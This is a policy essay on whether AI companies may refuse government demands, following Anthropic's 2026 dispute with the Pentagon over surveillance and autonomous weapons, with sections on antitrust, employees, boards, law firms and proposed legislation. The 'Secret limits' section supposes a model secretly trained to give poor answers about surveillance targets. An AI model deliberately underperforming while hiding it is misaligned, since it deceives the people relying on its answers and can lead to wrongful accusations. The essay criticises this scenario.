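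Four companies that each refused 95 percent of the time would protect the public about as well as one company that refused 80 percent of the time. These assumptions are generous, since only one of the four main developers refused the Pentagon's terms in 2026.

The companies' decisions also affect each other. If all four always made the same choice, and refused 80 percent of the time, the government's chance of success would fall from 59 percent to 20 percent. If they acted together half the time and independently the other half, it would be about 40 percent. But punishing one company could make the others more compliant. If Anthropic refused 80 percent of the time and punishing it reduced the others' chance of refusing to 50 percent, the government would succeed 90 percent of the time.

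A large difference in quality between models reduces the number of useful suppliers. If only one company's model could do the job, the government's chance of success would again be 20 percent, however many weaker models were on sale. The company's lead lasts only until a rival catches up, and until then the government has more reason to use the Defense Production Act. If an open-weight model could do the job, its developer could not refuse, so the government would always succeed.

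### Why companies can't simply agree to refuse

Companies could improve these odds by promising each other not to sell models for domestic surveillance. But Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and competitors who jointly refuse to sell except on certain terms risk violating it.

The Supreme Court considered a boycott of a government customer in *FTC v. Superior Court Trial Lawyers Association* (1990). Lawyers in Washington, D.C., who represented poor defendants had refused to take new cases until the city paid them more. They argued that higher pay would help their clients and that the boycott was political expression. The Court ruled against them because they were competitors trying to raise their own fees.

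AI companies could answer that they were not asking for more money, and cite *NAACP v. Claiborne Hardware* (1982), in which the Supreme Court protected a civil rights boycott of white merchants in Mississippi. But those boycotters were mostly customers seeking equal treatment, whereas AI companies would be competitors setting the terms of their own sales. The Court has also been unsympathetic to competitors who claim that competition is dangerous. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), it rejected the argument that engineers had to avoid competitive bidding to keep buildings safe.

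A narrow agreement between companies against mass surveillance might survive in court, but executives would be taking a serious risk, because violating the Sherman Act can be a crime. The Justice Department would decide whether to prosecute, and it answers to the president whose demand the executives had refused. The Defense Production Act offers an antitrust defense for some voluntary agreements, but only if the government sponsors them.

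Companies can still adopt the same limits independently, explain them publicly and lobby Congress together to make them law. But similar public positions don't bind anyone. In late February, Sam Altman told OpenAI's employees that the company shared Anthropic's red lines on surveillance and autonomous weapons. Shortly afterward, OpenAI signed with the Pentagon on different terms.

### Employees

Employee protests led Google to give up a military contract. In 2018, thousands of employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a Pentagon program that used the company's AI to help analyze drone footage, and about a dozen resigned. That June, Google said it would not renew the contract. It also published principles that ruled out AI for weapons and for surveillance that violated international norms.

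Project Maven continued without Google. Palantir took on much of the work, and its Maven software later used Claude. In February 2025, Google removed the pledges on weapons and surveillance from its principles, and in 2026 it accepted the Pentagon's "all lawful use" term. Google's employees had kept the company out of one project and obtained a policy that lasted almost seven years, but they didn't prevent the military from getting the technology.

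Google's management had also become less tolerant of protest. In 2024 it fired about 50 workers after sit-ins over a cloud contract with Israel. Workers who are easy to replace have little protection against such firings, but leading AI researchers have more because they are harder to replace and rival companies would gladly hire them.

During Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees signed an open letter titled *We Will Not Be Divided*. It asked their companies' leaders to jointly refuse to let the Pentagon use their models for domestic mass surveillance or for killing people without human oversight. Both companies signed agreements with the Pentagon anyway. Days later, after what Scientific American described as massive internal and public pressure, OpenAI added limits on surveillance to its contract. The employees' influence can't be separated from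 that of customers and critics, but together they seem to have changed the contract's wording, though not the decision to sign.

Some OpenAI and Google employees, acting in their personal capacities, also filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit in March. Anthropic lost there, and nothing in the outcome suggests that the brief helped. The brief did give the judges the views of people whose employers stood to gain from Anthropic's exclusion.

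Employees probably have the most influence before a company signs a government contract, when managers can still avoid a conflict by declining. Afterward, the company has a customer to satisfy, and most employees cannot see the classified work. They can still resign, which would matter most if the government wanted a new model and the engineers who knew how to train it left.

### Boards and trusts

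A chief executive who refuses a president needs a board that will tolerate the cost. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose. They can therefore defend an expensive refusal more easily if shareholders sue.

Anthropic also created a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company. Anthropic designed the trust to eventually elect a majority of the directors, so that investors could not replace the whole board when safety became expensive. But a large enough majority of shareholders can change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent.

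Amodei announced the February refusal himself, and there is no public evidence that the trust influenced it. The trust might matter more in a longer dispute, if investors demanded a new chief executive who would accept the Pentagon's terms.

OpenAI's experience is a reason for caution about such structures. OpenAI is a public benefit corporation controlled by a nonprofit, yet it accepted a contract that Anthropic would not. In November 2023, the nonprofit's board used its formal power to fire Altman. Nearly all of the roughly 770 employees then threatened to leave, many of them for jobs that Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, had offered. Altman returned within five days, and most of the directors who had fired him left the board.

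That dispute suggests that directors can't hold a position for long if employees and a major investor both oppose it, though it was not about a government demand. The same employees could protect a chief executive who refused a president, if they agreed with the refusal.

At Google and SpaceX, the founders hold enough votes to control the company, so a board is unlikely to keep refusing a government demand if the founders want to comply. Founder control would help if a founder wanted to resist, since other shareholders could not overrule the decision. It also means the president has only one or two people to persuade.

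### Investors and customers

Investors did not make Anthropic give in, and the company's valuation more than doubled between the refusal and June. A group of investors and foundations, including the Omidyar Network and the Nathan Cummings Foundation, supported it in the D.C. Circuit. But a court blocked most of the penalties within a month, so investors never had to value the company without its large commercial customers.

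Some of Anthropic's investors also have reasons to avoid a fight with the government. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia had invested in the company or agreed to, and all four were on the Pentagon's May list. They could profit from Anthropic's growth while selling the military some of what Anthropic had refused to provide. Such an investor might support a refusal that costs it nothing but oppose one that threatens its own contracts.

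Defense contractors gave in quickly. Lockheed Martin said it would follow the president's and the Pentagon's direction and expected "minimal impacts" because it did not depend on any one supplier of language models, according to Michigan Public's *Pentagon labels AI company Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026). Having other suppliers also gave Lockheed little reason to defend Anthropic.

Consumers responded more favorably, and Claude went to the top of Apple's US chart for free apps the weekend after Anthropic's refusal. App downloads bring in much less money than large business contracts, but they were evidence to OpenAI that its Pentagon deal was losing it goodwill. Consumers could react only because the refusal was public.

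### The law firms that settled and the ones that sued

Law firms came under similar pressure in 2025, when President Trump issued orders against firms associated with his opponents. The orders sought to suspend lawyers' security clearances, restrict their access to federal buildings and officials, and require government contractors to disclose whether they had hired the firms. Like Hegseth's ban on doing business with Anthropic, the disclosure requirement threatened the firms' private customers.

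Paul Weiss, a large New York law firm, settled within a week of receiving its executive order. Eight other firms followed, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump-Targeted Law Firms Fight DOJ Bid to Revive Orders*, and the nine promised nearly $1 billion in free legal work for causes the administration supported. The eight had not received orders but settled because they expected to be next, so the government got most of its concessions without having to issue an order or defend it in court.

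Perkins Coie, Jenner & Block, WilmerHale and Susman Godfrey sued instead, and each won in district court, according to States United's *Perkins Coie LLP v. U.S. Department of Justice*. The Miami Herald reported that the four judges, appointed by presidents of both parties, separately ruled the orders unconstitutional. The firms' lawyers could keep working while the government appealed.

The Justice Department said on March 2, 2026, that it would drop its appeals over the law firm executive orders, then decided to continue them. The D.C. Circuit allowed it to do so, according to the Washington Examiner's *Court allows DOJ to proceed with appeal over law firm executive orders*. On May 14, the government's lawyer emphasized the president's authority over security clearances, which courts rarely review, but made little progress, according to Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Makes Little Headway in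 Push to Revive Trump Law Firm Orders* (2026). The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Perkins Coie LLP v. U.S. Department of Justice* still listed the case as ongoing in August.

The law firms' appeal could also affect AI companies. The government argued that the First Amendment does not protect a law firm's commercial associations, including whom it hires. In September, a different panel of the same court treated Anthropic's refusal of a contract term as unprotected business conduct. Judge Neomi Rao, who joined that ruling, is also one of the three judges in the law firms' case, according to Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Trump Official, Obama Picks to Decide Big Law Orders Case* (2026). The firms have a stronger speech claim than Anthropic because the president objected to their clients, their lawyers and the views they had represented, rather than to their terms of sale.

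The deals made by the firms that settled were causing new conflicts with Trump by July 2026, according to Masnick, who also cited reporting that large firms were mostly absent from lawsuits against the administration's policies. The four firms that sued won rulings that other firms could rely on, but those rulings are of little use to someone who can't find a firm willing to take their case.

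## Whether a private company should be able to refuse

Many people would want an AI company to refuse if a president asked it to help spy on political opponents. But the power to refuse would also let the company's unelected executives turn down proper demands.

### The objection to a corporate veto

Voters can replace a president, and Congress can question a defense secretary or cut the department's budget, but neither can dismiss Anthropic's chief executive. The America First Policy Institute (AFPI), a think tank founded by former Trump officials, made this argument to the D.C. Circuit in April 2026. *AFPI files amicus brief supporting government authority in Anthropic case* (O'Neill, 2026) summarizes AFPI's position that decisions about war belong to officials who answer to the public, and that a company that markets itself as indispensable to the country's future cannot then decide when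 the country may use its technology to defend itself. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, wrote that month that operational control belongs to the president and the Pentagon, "not a tech company," according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict* (2026).

AFPI objects that Anthropic became embedded in military systems while keeping "a private veto over lawful operations." It does not claim that companies must work for the military, and Thayer accepts that a company may criticize the government and turn down its business.

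A supplier's power to refuse matters more when the military depends heavily on that supplier. In June 2026, a Pentagon official declared under oath that a government version of xAI's Grok had contributed to work behind strikes on 2,000 targets in 96 hours during the Iran war, according to Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026). If a supplier withdrew its model during such an operation, soldiers could die because of a decision made outside the chain of command.

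People with no tie to the administration have had similar worries. In 2022, Elon Musk refused Ukraine's request to activate SpaceX's Starlink satellite internet near Crimea for an attack on Russian ships. When this became public, Senator Elizabeth Warren called for an investigation because she thought the government, not one billionaire, should conduct foreign policy. Congress later acted on a related fear, that contractors could shut off or restrict a missile-defense system. According to Tech Policy Press' *The Good, Bad, and Really Weird AI Provisions*, the defense bill Congress passed in 2025 made one role in missile defense "inherently governmental," which means the government must perform it itself.

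A company with this much power could also use it for its own benefit. It might offer to lift a limit in return for weaker regulation, or enforce its limits only against presidents it opposed.

Even groups that supported Anthropic had doubts about the limits it set. ACLU and CDT's *Unopposed Motion of the American Civil Liberties Union* (2026) cites reporting that the company had not objected to Claude being used on information collected under FISA. That information could include Americans' messages collected under Section 702, so Anthropic's idea of mass surveillance may have been narrower than many of its supporters assumed.

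### Four replies

The first reply is that refusing to sell something differs from controlling how the military operates. The Society for the Rule of Law, a group of conservative lawyers that includes former Republican officials, argued in a brief that Anthropic may configure its products as it sees fit, just as the Pentagon may refuse to buy them. The Taxpayers Protection Alliance Foundation (2026), a free-market group, agreed that the government may decline to contract with a company that will not meet its terms, but objected to the blacklisting that followed.

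Anthropic's offer to help with a handover supports this reply, as FIRE, the Cato Institute and other groups noted in their *Brief of Amici Curiae FIRE et al* (2026). Anthropic's refusal left the Pentagon free to use another company's model, whereas a true veto would have stopped an operation. The reply is weaker when applied to Anthropic's suggestion that the Pentagon ask it for exceptions, which would have given its executives a say in particular operations.

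A second reply is that contracts often limit how customers use a product. Software licenses do, and some military suppliers restrict who may repair their equipment. FIRE and the other groups stressed that Anthropic's limits applied from the start of its Pentagon contract, so the company did not add them after the customer had become dependent. The limit on autonomous weapons resembles a manufacturer's safety warning, since Amodei thought Claude was too unreliable for that use. The limit on surveillance is mostly a moral judgment, because Claude might do that work very well. Contract law lets a company make that judgment, but this does not show that the company will judge wisely.

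The third reply is that the executive branch interprets the word "lawful" first, and often in secret. For nearly a decade, the NSA collected records of virtually every American phone call under a law that covered only records "relevant" to an investigation. ACLU and CDT explain that the government had secretly read "relevant" to include almost all call records. People who sue over such programs rarely get a ruling on whether they are legal. The government argues that the plaintiffs cannot show it watched them. If they can, it may invoke the state secrets privilege to withhold evidence on national security grounds.

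This reply also weakens the argument from elections. Voters could not punish anyone for the phone program until they knew about it, and surveillance of a president's opponents could make the next election less fair. But a company is not necessarily a better judge of the law than the government, since it usually knows less about the program.

The last reply is that surveillance law has not kept up with technology. The Stored Communications Act of 1986, for instance, does not cover data brokers. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court held that the government needed a warrant for seven days of a suspect's phone-location records. The Defense Intelligence Agency has called that decision "narrow" and maintains that it does not cover data the agency buys. According to a 2022 report for the director of national intelligence, the government could never have compelled billions of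 people to carry tracking devices, yet smartphones have had this effect. AI can now connect phone-location records to names.

A critic could answer that fixing an outdated law is Congress's job. The House passed a bill in 2024 to ban most government purchases of such data, but the Senate did not. It is hard to know whether that was a democratic choice or just inertia. If a company refuses in the meantime, Congress can still overrule it, but a surveillance system may be hard to dismantle once agencies rely on it.

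### When only one company can do the job

If the government cannot buy elsewhere, a company that declines to sell also decides whether the operation happens. The Pentagon was close to this position with Mythos, whose cyber capabilities Anthropic's rivals could not match. The first two replies are much weaker in this case because the government cannot reject the company's terms and find a better offer. The third and fourth are as strong as before, because having a single supplier does not make the government's lawyers more reliable or the law more up to date.

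A sole supplier is the hardest case for anyone who wants companies to restrain presidents, because its refusal does the most to prevent misuse but also gives the most power to unelected executives.

American law has long limited monopolies' freedom to choose their customers. Electric utilities, for example, generally have to serve everyone in their area on reasonable terms. A similar duty could stop an AI company from refusing all business with the military. It would not clearly force the company to drop its limits, because a utility's basic duty is to treat similar customers alike, and Anthropic did not offer Claude to anyone without the two limits.

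The government has better ways to deal with a sole supplier than punishing it. It can pay to develop a second supplier, or ask Congress for a law that compels supply for specific purposes. Such a law could require help with missile defense but not with surveillance of protesters. Until Congress passes one, a sole supplier should be slower than other companies to refuse ordinary defense work, but it has no stronger duty than they do to help a government spy on its citizens.

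### Secret limits and lawful abuse

If a company accepted an "any lawful use" term but secretly trained its model to give poor answers about surveillance targets, none of the four replies would justify it. The government never agreed to the limit, and it would not know that it needed another supplier. An analyst might trust a bad answer and accuse the wrong person. FIRE and the other groups argued that Claude's safeguards express Anthropic's values and so deserve First Amendment protection, but it is hard to see how that argument would cover a hidden safeguard.

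The supply-chain laws are well suited to a case in which a company hides a limit in its model. Hwang and Roland, in *Amicus Brief in Anthropic v. U.S. Department of War*, supported Anthropic but thought the Pentagon's power over supply-chain risks deserved "serious respect." They noted that Congress had defined those risks in technical terms, which would fit a hidden limit much better than a contract dispute. A refusal that the company documents and the customer can test is not hidden, even if the company trains it into the model.

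A demand can also be legal but abusive. Suppose the Department of Homeland Security buys location data and asks a company for a list of everyone who has attended several protests against ICE, and the courts would allow it. The company can no longer refuse on the grounds that the government may have misread the law. It can still rely on its freedom to decline and on any limit in its contract, and its best reason to refuse is that the law hasn't kept up with the technology. But it has to decide what counts as abuse, and an executive who supported the president's opponents might call a legitimate fraud investigation abusive.

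A useful test of a refusal is whether people would accept it from a company whose politics they disliked. A ban on profiling peaceful protesters could pass this test if it protected opponents of abortion as well as opponents of ICE, but a policy of refusing only one party's presidents would fail it.

### One rule applied to two refusals

Under one possible rule, a company may refuse any use it has ruled out publicly, in advance and for every administration, as long as it does not interfere with a model it has already delivered. Two hypothetical cases can help test this rule. In the first, an agency wants to search Americans' messages without the warrants the law requires. In the second, the Navy wants help planning a strike that Congress has authorized, but the company's executives oppose the war.

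The rule permits both refusals if the company's policy covers them. It prevents favoritism and sabotage, but it does not separate a refusal that protects the public from one that obstructs a legitimate decision. Other principles do so only by making someone judge the demand:

| Principle | Unlawful surveillance | Lawful strike | Does it separate them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officials decide every use | Company must help | Company must help | No |
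| Companies choose what they sell | May refuse | May refuse | No |
| Companies may set limits openly and in advance | May refuse | May refuse | No |
| Companies may refuse only illegal uses | May refuse | Must help | Yes, but the executive judges legality first |
| Companies may refuse uses that weaken the public's control over government | May refuse | Must usually help | Yes, but the company judges the threat |

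The timing of a refusal should matter too. A company should be free to decline either job before it signs a contract, which is consistent with Thayer's own position. Once soldiers depend on its model, a company that merely dislikes a lawful strike should keep its agreement and help the military find a replacement before it leaves. Cutting off service immediately is easier to defend if the government is breaking the law or attacking the public's ability to remove it from office.

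### Moving the limits into law

Congress could avoid some of these problems by setting the limits itself. The Pentagon could not escape a law by changing AI suppliers, and elected legislators would have chosen the rules.

Senator Elissa Slotkin introduced the AI Guardrails Act on March 17, 2026, MeriTalk reported. Her office's *AI Guardrails Act 1 Pager* (2026) describes bans on military use of AI for domestic mass surveillance, nuclear launches, and autonomous weapons that kill without human authorization. In June, Senator Kirsten Gillibrand proposed similar limits in the *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (2026). Senator Adam Schiff's bill would also protect whistleblowers, according to Gizmodo's *Democrats Want a Military AI Restriction Law Following Anthropic's Pentagon Fallout*, which could help expose abuses that a supplier cannot see.

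Some of these ideas got into the Senate's version of the annual defense bill. On June 10, the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft that largely followed a bill from two senior Democrats, Chris Coons and Jack Reed, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The committee's Republican majority accepted the text, which would require autonomous weapons to let people supervise and stop them and require the military to keep records of how the weapons select targets.

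Just Security found that the Senate text prohibits the same three kinds of use as Slotkin's bill. The Senate text drops her exception, which would have let the defense secretary waive the autonomous-weapons ban in extraordinary circumstances. But the Arms Control Association judged its protections against domestic surveillance less specific than those in the other Democratic bills. This is a serious weakness because vague wording would again leave the executive branch to decide what counts as surveillance.

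The House passed its own version by 216–212, according to Defense Daily's *House Narrowly Votes To Pass $1.15 Trillion FY ‘27 NDAA*. Its safeguards are looser and include a program for reporting AI failures and an update to the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons. An amendment proposed for the House floor (House Rules Committee, 2026) would have barred the Pentagon from funding AI for surveillance that would require a warrant if police did it. Such a ban would do little about purchased data as long as the government maintained that it could buy the data without a warrant.

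Congress had not finished the defense bill by mid-November. In late October, the Center for American Progress was still urging it to include strong limits (*Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*, 2026). On November 12, Democrats were trying to remove a separate measure on technology cooperation with Israel (Ioanes, *Democrats push to remove US-Israel tech measure from defense bill*, 2026). Even if the Senate's limits survive, they cover the military but not the FBI or the Department of Homeland Security, which do much of the government's domestic surveillance.

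Efforts to protect companies that refuse have made less progress. On March 4, Representative Sam Liccardo forced a committee vote on his proposal to ban retaliation against AI vendors, according to his office's *Rep. Sam Liccardo Forces Vote on Pentagon’s Misguided AI Posture* (2026). The committee rejected it, according to Nextgov's *House amendment responding to Pentagon-Anthropic conflict fails committee vote* (2026).

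A narrower law would be easier to reconcile with democratic control of the military. It could let an agency stop buying from a company for any ordinary reason, and exclude a company that hid limits in its product, but forbid officials to drive away a company's other customers. It would also protect companies not involved in the dispute. Jennifer Huddleston of the Cato Institute warned that blacklisting Anthropic would show other firms what the government was willing to do to change their products, and might encourage foreign governments to make similar threats.

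Congress could also require the Pentagon to publish the usage terms in its AI contracts. Just Security's comparison of the Senate bills mentions no such requirement. The closest provision may be in Gillibrand's bill, which would require the Pentagon to notify Congress about certain high-consequence uses of AI but would allow delays for national security.

The Pentagon could publish how a contract defines surveillance, and who settles disputes over it, without revealing any operation. Voters could then judge the limits a company had demanded and the ones the government had rejected. They still could not tell whether the Pentagon obeyed the contract, so Congress would also need inspectors with access to the classified work.
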